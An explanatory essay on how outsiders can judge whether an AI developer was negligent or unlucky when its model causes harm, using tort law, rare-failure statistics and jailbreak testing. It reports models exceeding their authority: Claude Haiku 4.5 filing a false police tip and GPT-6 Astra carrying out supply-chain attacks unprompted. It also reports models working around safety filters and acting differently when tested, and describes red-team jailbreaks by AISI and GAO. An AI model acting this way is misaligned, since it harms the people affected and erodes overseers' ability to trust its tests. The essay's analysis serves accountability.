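# Telling Developer Negligence from Unavoidable Failure after an AI Model Does Harm

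## Broken promises, negligence and bad luck

When an AI model plays a part in a death, a fraud or a cyberattack, customers, courts, regulators, investors, journalists and rival firms have to decide how far to blame the developer, though none of them saw its work directly. The developer may have broken a promise about safety, worked carelessly, or done all that anyone could reasonably ask and had bad luck. To judge, these outsiders can use tools from negligence law, accident investigation and the theory of repeated games, which studies how parties who deal with one another repeatedly reward and punish past conduct.

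On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Two weeks later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had shut down her account the previous June. An automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had examined it, but they had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for going to the police. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that the threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", so by its own account the company followed its rule.

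Outsiders had little evidence against which to check that explanation. For ten months, they had to judge OpenAI by the deaths, the company's statements and some leaks. The Next Web (2026) reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the shooter's account, that some had recommended telling the police, and that leadership had overruled them. Plaintiffs who sued in September blamed the company's global affairs team for that decision, and OpenAI denied the claim, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The best evidence was the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI fought to keep secret, though unnamed sources gave parts of them to the press. A federal judge in California did not order their release until December 3, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*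 (2026). The order set the release for December 8 and excluded the passages on weapons and explosives.

### How developers test models, and what they promise

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge number of examples to produce text in reply to what a user types. Developers don't write its replies out as rules, so nobody can tell from the code what the model will do. It may also give different answers to the same question. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model comes into use. Developers first train it on large amounts of data, then refine it by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They test whether it can give dangerous help, and they often have people attack it to find weak points. They also add safeguards around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests and replies.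 After release, they monitor how people use it and fix problems.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. Jailbreaks have become harder to find, but Bengio and colleagues judge that the success rate "remains relatively high" and that developers still cannot fully stop their systems from helping with even plainly criminal acts.

Developers make promises in safety frameworks, which are published statements of the tests, thresholds and safeguards they will apply to their strongest models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The promises are typically conditional. For example, a developer may promise to tighten security, restrict use and monitor it in real time if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Among the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, some companies made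 firmer commitments than others. Meta said it would not release a model that it rated a "high" risk, while Microsoft said that a "high" rating would lead to further review and mitigations.

Frameworks also leave much out. OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It did not cover users who might be planning a shooting. The threshold OpenAI cited after Tumbler Ridge came from a separate protocol for referrals to the police. Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standard audit exists. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

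### Promise and care

A developer breaks a promise when it does not do what it said it would do, whether or not harm follows. It is negligent when it fails to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken, given what was known or knowable at the time. In American law, a company owes this duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. A developer that has promised nothing therefore still has to be careful, and a victim can sue without ever having heard of a safety framework.

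Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities; AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) gives the use of dynamite as an example.

An unavoidable failure is harm that would have happened even if the developer had taken reasonable care. The definition concerns what caused the harm, so even a careless developer can have an unavoidable failure. If a company skips an obvious test, but the test would have missed the flaw that caused the harm, the company was negligent and the harm was unavoidable. A victim might well lose in court because she must show that the carelessness caused her injury, but a customer would still have good reason to distrust the company's next model.

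A developer can keep its promises without taking care, and vice versa. In the invented cases below, four developers each release a model that someone then uses to write malicious software.

| | Reasonable care | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise kept** | Developer A promises that outside specialists will attack its safeguards for four weeks. They do, and A fixes what they find. Months later a user invents a jailbreak of a kind that nobody had described. | Developer B promises to "run safety tests before release". It runs one short automated test, although its own staff have warned that the safeguards often give way in long conversations. They give way in one. |
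| **Promise broken** | Developer C promises 1,000 hours of outside testing. The testing firm goes bankrupt after 700. C's own staff do the rest, and C opens the model only to customers it has vetted. One of them finds a jailbreak that no tester had come near. | Developer D promises to hold back any model that gives real help with malicious software. Tests show that the new model does. D releases it on schedule and keeps the results to itself. |

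B kept its promise because it had promised almost nothing. A developer chooses how much to promise, and it can promise far less than a careful company would do. C broke its promise of 1,000 hours of outside testing, but if a reasonable developer would have bought 300, C was still well above the standard of care. C's customers may still have a complaint, especially if C kept quiet about the missing hours, because they may have chosen C for the 1,000 it promised. But that complaint is about honesty, and it is little evidence of whether C builds models carefully.

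OpenAI's account of Tumbler Ridge puts the company in A's position, while the plaintiffs, who allege negligence, put it nearer to B's. Two facts seem to favour the plaintiffs. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today. That is weak evidence of earlier carelessness, since a careful company also changes its rules after a disaster, and a looser threshold would mean reporting more people who never meant to hurt anyone. The report that some employees wanted to call the police in June 2025 matters more because it bears on what the company could have known at the time, but its weight depends on what those employees had read and how often they raised the alarm about users who turned out to be harmless.

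The company also missed a second account, which the shooter opened after the ban. O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had not caught her. Even a very good system misses someone now and then, so outsiders would need to know the error rate of OpenAI's system to tell whether it was good or bad.

### Three kinds of harmful behaviour

What outsiders need to find out also depends on how the model came to do harm.

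Some users deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly asked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help in planning attacks. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that safeguards triggered on all four platforms, but the testers got past them on each one and obtained a plan in less than 12 hours. Because all four companies failed, the failure alone doesn't show that any one of them was more careless than the others. It may be that nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that would have held. But the testers used common techniques, and a developer can hardly claim that misuse by a well-known method was unforeseeable. To judge whether a developer was negligent after a jailbreak, it helps to know how widely known the technique was and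 what the developer had done about it.

A dangerous capability can also be discovered after release, even if earlier tests found no sign of it. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become more likely, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. People also build software around a finished model that lets it plan, remember and use other programs, so it may become able to do things it could not do in the developer's tests. In these cases, an outsider needs to know which tests the developer ran and whether they could have found the capability if it was present. A careful developer may act even when test results are inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A late discovery is more serious if the developer has let people download the model, because it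 cannot recall the copies.

A model may, on rare occasions, produce a harmful output for an ordinary user who was not trying to get around its safeguards. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site to indicate that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. The tip ended up as spam and did no damage. Other cases are far more serious, and the parties dispute whether the output was a rare accident. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan to kill him. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after he formed an intense bond with a chatbot on the Character.AI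 platform, blames the chatbot's humanlike design and its lack of safeguards. One conversation cannot settle such a dispute, because a reply that occurs once in ten million conversations may read exactly like one that occurs whenever a lonely teenager talks to the system for long enough. Settling it requires evidence of how often the output occurs and among which users.

Real cases can mix these kinds. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs complain about what ChatGPT said to someone who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems. They are also suing over a user OpenAI had already caught and banned.

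### Why reputation depends on the distinction

Failures already expose developers to many lawsuits. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge alone. Ortutay notes that critics of the industry blame lax security at the companies for many of the recent incidents with AI agents, which are models that act on their own on the internet. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

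Whether these costs make developers more careful depends on which developers bear them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful work costs a developer $5 million and lowers the chance of a serious public failure from 10% to 8%. A developer loses $100 million in business whenever outsiders blame it for a failure. If outsiders blame the developer for every failure, a careless company expects to lose $10 million and a careful one $8 million. Care saves $2 million but costs $5 million, so a company that looks only at its profits will not take the extra care. If outsiders excuse every failure, care saves nothing. If they blame only careless developers, care saves the full $10 million.

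This can work even if outsiders sometimes misjudge. Suppose that after a failure they correctly identify whether the developer was careful or careless with probability *a*, which is the same in both cases. The careless company then expects to lose 10*a* million dollars and the careful one 8(1 − *a*) million. Care pays for itself when the difference, 18*a* − 8, is greater than 5, which happens once *a* passes about 72%. If outsiders judged at random, care would save only $1 million in expected penalties. A large enough penalty for every failure (over $250 million in this example) could also make care worthwhile without any judgement of fault, which is part of the case for strict liability.

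Promises can become uninformative in a similar way. If outsiders always accept bad luck as an explanation, D can copy A's safety framework word for word, and customers cannot tell the two companies apart. Punishing only broken promises would not help much either. Developers would learn to write like B, and the likely result is what AI Frontiers calls "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. Outsiders also cannot ignore a broken promise whenever the work behind it was careful, as C's was, because any developer could then advertise 1,000 hours of testing and deliver 300.

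## Why a carefully tested model can still do harm

In the invented example, Developer A was careful, yet someone still used its model to write malicious software. This can happen because a language model's replies are partly random, users type things that no tester thought of, some users try to break the safeguards, and other people keep building tools that make a finished model more capable. A developer can do a lot about some of these problems and very little about others, so bad luck is a better excuse for some failures than for others.

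### Rare failures and small tests

A language model writes its reply one fragment at a time. At each step it gives every possible next fragment a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question may therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a particular prompt produces a particular kind of output its elicitation probability. The researchers found that many prompts, including jailbreaks that a model refuses nearly every time, have a small elicitation probability rather than zero.

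Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in ten million. Someone who talked to it every day for a lifetime would probably never see this happen. In a billion conversations, though, the developer should expect about 100 such failures.

Tests before release will almost certainly miss a flaw that appears once in ten million conversations. If the developer runs 100,000 test conversations, there is a 99% chance that none shows the flaw. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* clean tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean tests, that limit is 0.3%, so the model could still fail nearly three million times in a billion conversations. To rule out a rate of one in ten million with the same confidence,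 the developer needs about 30 million tests without a failure.

Typical test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, according to Jones and colleagues, while models in use handle billions a day. A developer could automate 30 million tests, but a program would have to grade the replies. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the staff have 3,000 false alarms to read. And if they find a real failure and retrain the model to fix it, they have to repeat the tests on the new model.

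The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. They rarely are, because people use a new model for things they never tried with the old one. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions a few cases in which a model recognised the test and acted differently. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes that model's tests and results, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

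Some developers also publish failure rates from use inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety filters or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. This figure is only an upper limit, but at a billion outputs it would allow almost 100,000 cases.

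### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a way to learn about rare failures without running millions of tests. An ordinary test records only whether a reply was harmful. For each prompt, they measured the probability that it would draw a harmful reply, even when the model refused. They found that the highest probability in a sample of prompts rises along a fairly predictable curve as the sample grows.

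To see how the forecast works, suppose the worst prompt in a typical batch of 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing harmful instructions, and the worst in a batch of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer that tried 1,000 prompts and saw only refusals could therefore work out that someone who tries 100,000 has a real chance of getting harmful instructions.

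The method gives each prompt the score ψ = −log(−log *p*), where *p* is its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores will often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

To test the method, researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce that answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000. The method's forecasts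 were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they falsely reassure the developer.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while real ones can be millions of times larger. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from refusals. The method therefore helps with the randomness of replies but not with new kinds of prompt or determined attackers. It does weaken a developer's excuse that clean tests gave no sign of a failure, because sampling the same prompts more heavily might have produced a warning.

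### How long safeguards last against experts

Clean tests offer even less assurance against people who want the model to fail, because they can read each reply and try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 99% in 500, and an attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer. When AISI tested four models in May 2024, it got harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases by repeating basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. In one test, OpenAI now scores its models by the number of attempts an attacker gets, and a model that faces *n* attacks passes only if it withstands all of them. An attacker who succeeds can also publish the method, and anyone who looks it up may then be able to cause a failure that had a one in ten million chance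 before launch.

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested, but finding them had become harder. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. Its experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the later one.

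In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and could not verify the company's final fix, The Decoder reported. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and had four private firms attack the safeguards for over a month. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, according to the model's system card. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

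Two models released in September 2026 seem to have held up better. Four private firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for a version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, made about 6,500 requests to Claude Fable 5.1 over about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, the firm's testers got a working attack program, but only with help from a second, weaker model.

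These figures do not form a single series, because the testers had different targets and different definitions of success. The developers also hired the private firms and published the results themselves. AISI had help that criminals don't get. For GPT-5.6, it could see OpenAI's exact policy wording and read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations. Even so, OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on deep learning, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness "probably impossible".

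In the month before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. By June 12 the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around those safeguards. They had induced the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model until July 1.

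According to Anthropic, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of a cyber jailbreak. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0. Anthropic gives the example of a model that someone tricks into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would rate 0. A developer has an interest in low ratings for its own jailbreaks, but Anthropic is right that it is hard to judge the danger of a jailbreak without knowing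 what the attacker gained.

### Differences between developers

Competing models released at about the same time differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak, so jailbreaks are not purely a matter of bad luck. Among recent releases, AISI found that some systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took its specialists many hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, AISI's Xander Davies put the time needed to jailbreak different companies' latest models at roughly 30 minutes to five hours.

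AISI attributes differences in how well models resist attack mainly to how much effort and money a company has put into its defences, and to which of its systems it chooses to protect most strongly. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance in data from a public attack competition (R² = 0.097). Resistance also depends heavily on the subject of the request, since companies defend some areas much more than others, but AISI found a large gap between two recent frontier models even when it asked both for help with biological misuse.

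AISI's explanation deserves weight because it has worked with the leading companies on their safeguards. But outsiders cannot check the explanation without spending figures, which AISI did not publish. AISI also did not name the companies, so a customer can learn that some developers' safeguards fail quickly, but not which developers are affected.

Differences between developers' failure rates show that part of a developer's rate depends on its choices. Suppose two developers each handle a billion conversations. The first uses a filter and has 100 serious failures. The second doesn't use the filter and has 400. Nobody could have predicted any one of the 400, because each depended on what a user typed and on randomness in how the model generates text. But the second developer could have predicted the total, and 300 of those failures are due to the missing filter. Running the conversations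 through the first developer's filter might show which 300. If the first developer had instead achieved its lower rate by training its model differently, there might be no way to tell.

The murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police was unpredictable in the same limited sense. No tester would have thought of that form on that website, but a model that carries out invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages for long enough will submit something it shouldn't.

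### Dangerous abilities found after launch

A scaffold, the software built around a finished model, can make the model considerably more capable. AISI compared models that had only a basic scaffold with the best agents built by outside programmers, using a standard set of software engineering problems. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model with a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. The gap had narrowed by AISI's latest tests, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the problems had become too easy to show a difference.

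Standard tests can also miss an ability because they limit how much computing an agent can use. In 2026 AISI reported that raising this limit changes both the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. With the cybersecurity firm Irregular, it also found that recent models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers allow them more computing. A developer that tests with little computing may honestly report that a model lacks an ability that a patient, well-funded user will later find.

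Outsiders can also discover dangerous behaviour by designing a new test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and reported that it was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On September 28, AISI published a new evaluation that tested Astra in simulations. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs rely on) without being asked, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be right, since a model can improve on one set of tasks and get worse on another. Because AISI's evaluation was new, OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not having used it, though it could have built a similar one.

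A developer cannot test a model with tools that do not exist yet, but it can expect better tools within months, since this has happened with one model after another. It can leave a margin for that when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and test again when the tools improve. A developer that does neither has a weak case for calling it a surprise when better tools are later used to find a dangerous capability.

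### What the developer could have prevented

Some failures would have happened whatever safeguards the developer had used, because no known technique prevents them, and these are the cases where a developer can most credibly claim bad luck. One likely example is a new universal jailbreak that takes a skilled team days to find, since the best-defended models have all needed repairs after experts attacked them. Another is a harmful reply so rare that even a very large test would probably have missed it.

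Other failures can be prevented, but doing so takes a lot of staff time and computing, like the 700,000 hours of chip time OpenAI used on GPT-5.6. It also burdens users, because a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted more routine programming work. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, found a similar tradeoff at OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6, but it also refused nearly one in 20 harmless requests, up from one in 100. Whether the standard of care requires a developer to accept such drawbacks depends on the harm that doing so would prevent.

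Developers could also have prevented some failures with little work. The attack that AISI used to break one system in 10 minutes was already public, and some systems answered malicious requests from AISI without any jailbreak. A developer can keep a list of published attacks and run it against every new model, as OpenAI did with known jailbreaks before it released Astra. The police tip may also have been easy to prevent, since whoever ran that exercise could probably have stopped the model from submitting forms to real websites. But a well-known attack can still take a lot of work to block, which may be why the GAO's testers succeeded against all four chatbots.

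Failures become easier to prevent as techniques improve and spread. An attack that no developer could have stopped in early 2024 may have been hard to stop a year later and may be easy to stop now. An outsider therefore needs to know what defences were available both when the developer released the model and when the harm occurred. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can add new defences at any time, but it cannot add them to copies that people have already downloaded. AISI notes that people can also cheaply remove the trained refusals from those copies.

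"No known technique prevents it" is an incomplete defence, because a developer can usually also withhold a model or restrict who may use it. Anthropic, for example, gave only a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. If a developer knows that its safeguards will sometimes fail and that a failure could be catastrophic, it may be able to prevent the harm by limiting the release, even if it cannot prevent the jailbreak.

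## What reasonable care asks of a developer

A developer could almost always have done more for safety, such as testing for another two weeks, tightening a filter or admitting fewer customers. Negligence law requires only the precautions a reasonable developer would have taken, so outsiders need a way to tell which of the omitted precautions it required.

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes what a victim must show to be more likely than not in an American court. The developer must have owed her a duty of care and breached it by taking too little care. The breach must have caused her injury, meaning that she would not have been injured without it, and the link between the two must not be too remote or unforeseeable, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. Finally, the injury must be of a kind the law compensates, usually harm to her body or property.

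A developer's duty of care is seldom disputed when a model contributes to a death, but a claim for purely financial or emotional harm may fail at once for lack of a duty, however careless the developer was. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this gap with a parrot that escapes from its trainer and says plausible things about the stock market. A listener who buys shares because of what it said and loses money cannot sue the trainer. Under existing doctrine, a customer defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent is in much the same position. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Until they do, a court that dismisses such a case for lack of a duty has not decided whether the developer was careful.

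### Weighing a precaution against the harm

The best-known test for breach comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, ran into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and with someone aboard to raise the alarm, nearby tugs could have kept it afloat. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. He compared the burden B of keeping someone aboard with the probability P that the barge would break away and the loss L if it did. The owner should have taken the precaution if

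B < P × L.

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes software, and its safety staff ask for two more weeks of testing. The delay would cost $20 million: $5 million for testers and computing, and $15 million in lost business. The staff estimate a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that criminals will use to shut down hospital computers, causing $3 billion in losses (L). They think the extra tests would have a 50% chance of finding the flaw in time to fix it. P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of harm, so here it is one percentage point. P × L is $30 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so the developer should wait.

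Now suppose the staff's 2% may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Chance of the flaw | P (reduction from extra tests) | P × L | Wait, at a cost of $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | $3 million | No |
| 2% | 1% | $30 million | Yes |
| 20% | 10% | $300 million | Yes |

The answer changes when P equals B/L, which is about 0.67% and well inside the range. Errors of this size are common. Even in the laboratory, more than a quarter of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were off by more than a factor of ten.

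Not knowing P is a poor excuse. If the three values in the table are equally likely, the average P is 3.7% and the delay prevents an expected $111 million of harm, so the developer should wait. If the developer instead has good reason to assign probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% to the lowest, middle and highest values, the average falls to 0.28%, the expected harm prevented falls to $8.4 million, and it may release on time. But it should still try to learn more first. If a quick trial could reveal the true value, the developer would wait only in the two worse cases, for an expected gain of $3.7 million. Refusing to spend $500,000 on that trial would be careless, even if the developer was right, given what it knew, not to wait two weeks.

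B and L also depend on whose gains and losses count. L includes what the hospitals and their patients lose, whether or not the developer could pay for it. Ramakrishnan stresses that AI models bring large benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, and that courts should weigh these too. If the two-week delay also kept a useful tool from people to whom it was worth $15 million, B would rise to $35 million and the developer could release on schedule. But most of the $15 million in lost business may go to a rival. That would be a real loss to the developer but hardly any loss to the public, and without it B is only $5 million.

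Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Under the standard California instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about. A developer has to defend its figure for B if it says the delay was too expensive, and a low P if it says nobody could have expected the harm. Its staff's estimates may be the best evidence on P.

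### Industry custom

Developers often defend themselves by saying they followed industry practice. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed a forecast that could have led them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs at fault because a reliable set was cheap. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

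Choi applies the same rule to AI, so complying with industry standards is not enough if the whole industry takes too few precautions. The fact that all four chatbots failed the Government Accountability Office's test therefore does not clear the companies. If a better defence was available at a reasonable price, all four may have taken too few precautions.

Industry custom is stronger evidence against a developer that falls below it than for one that meets it. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A company that skips a test all its rivals run will struggle to argue that the test was impractical.

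According to Choi, a reasonable developer has to know the techniques in common use but need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. The tugs' radios fell between the two, since they were proven and cheap but not yet in common use. Testing every new model against a list of published jailbreaks is a similar precaution today. A developer that skipped this test would have a weak defence even if half its competitors did the same.

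### When a promise becomes evidence

A developer's own safety framework can also help show what care required, though it doesn't set the legal standard. It bears on the quantities in Hand's formula. A framework that names a danger shows that the developer foresaw it. If the framework also commits the developer to a test, the developer presumably thought the test was worth the burden.

How much a broken promise proves depends on what the developer promised. In the invented cases, Developer D released a model that it had promised to hold back. That is powerful evidence of negligence, because D had identified the danger and chosen the remedy itself. Developer C promised 1,000 hours of outside testing and completed only 700. That is far weaker evidence, because although the promise shows that C thought 1,000 hours was feasible, it doesn't show that a careful developer needed that many.

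An old objection to using such promises as evidence is that it punishes the companies that promise most. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court kept a streetcar company's rulebook from the jury, reasoning that otherwise the companies with the most cautious rules would face the strictest standard. Many American courts now let jurors hear about a company's internal rules but do not treat breaking them as negligence in itself.

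That compromise answers part of the objection. Developer C can explain why it promised 1,000 hours and show that 700 were plenty. Promising almost nothing does not protect Developer B, because a plaintiff can use other companies' frameworks to show which tests were known and affordable. A detailed framework from one developer therefore lets outsiders expect more of all developers.

But B still has an advantage. A plaintiff can show that C or D committed a breach by comparing what they did with what they wrote, while against B she has to rely on expert testimony. That gives companies another reason to write like B. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish frameworks, so those developers can't stay silent, but they can still write the frameworks in vague language.

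Vague public standards are little better as evidence, because a plaintiff can hardly prove that a company broke a standard that sets no threshold. Choi gives the example of the AI Risk Management Framework, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists principles such as safety, fairness and resilience but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". The institute concedes that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure these qualities.

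A developer's promises may also help establish that it owes a duty of care. In 2023, several developers voluntarily promised the US government that they would test for misuse and other dangers. Ramakrishnan argues that governments plausibly held back from regulating partly because of such promises, so the companies should not be free to later deny any responsibility. Ramakrishnan admits that this stretches the usual rule that the person suing must have personally relied on the promise. Even if courts accept the argument, they would still have to decide how much care the developer owed.

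### Foreseeing what nobody can predict exactly

A defendant is negligent only if a reasonable person could have foreseen a risk of harm. Developers of language models cannot predict exactly what their models will write or do, and some scholars think the foreseeability test therefore fails for them. Abungu (2026) collects these scholars' arguments in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. Yavar Bathaee asks how a court can expect a reasonable person to foresee what an AI system's own builders could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that if nobody can forecast how an AI system might cause harm, nobody can know which precautions would be enough. They add that even when someone has plainly made a mistake with the system, its unforeseeable behaviour often breaks the causal link between the mistake and the injury.

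These arguments are persuasive only if the law requires people to foresee the details of a harm, and it usually doesn't require that for breach. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers. Neither could have predicted whom or what they would hit. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

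AI developers, like drivers, can often foresee a kind of failure but not the specific incident. Nobody at Anthropic could have foreseen the false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, but a failure of that general kind was foreseeable.

Developers themselves have also described many of the dangers. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, a company that publicly warns of serious misuse makes it easier for a court to find that the misuse was foreseeable. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point, according to Ramakrishnan. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect that someone might try to use such a model to make a weapon.

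Deciding how broadly to describe the risk is difficult. "A language model might cause harm" is broad enough to cover everything, while "this user will persuade this model to write this program on this date" is too specific for anyone to foresee. A plaintiff will choose a broad description and the developer a narrow one. American law makes the choice harder to predict because foreseeability can come up at three stages. In most states, judges consider it when deciding whether there was a duty, and jurors consider it again for breach and proximate cause. Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states have dropped it from the duty decision. A case could therefore reach a jury in Arizona when a judge elsewhere would have dismissed it because the chain of events was too strange to foresee.

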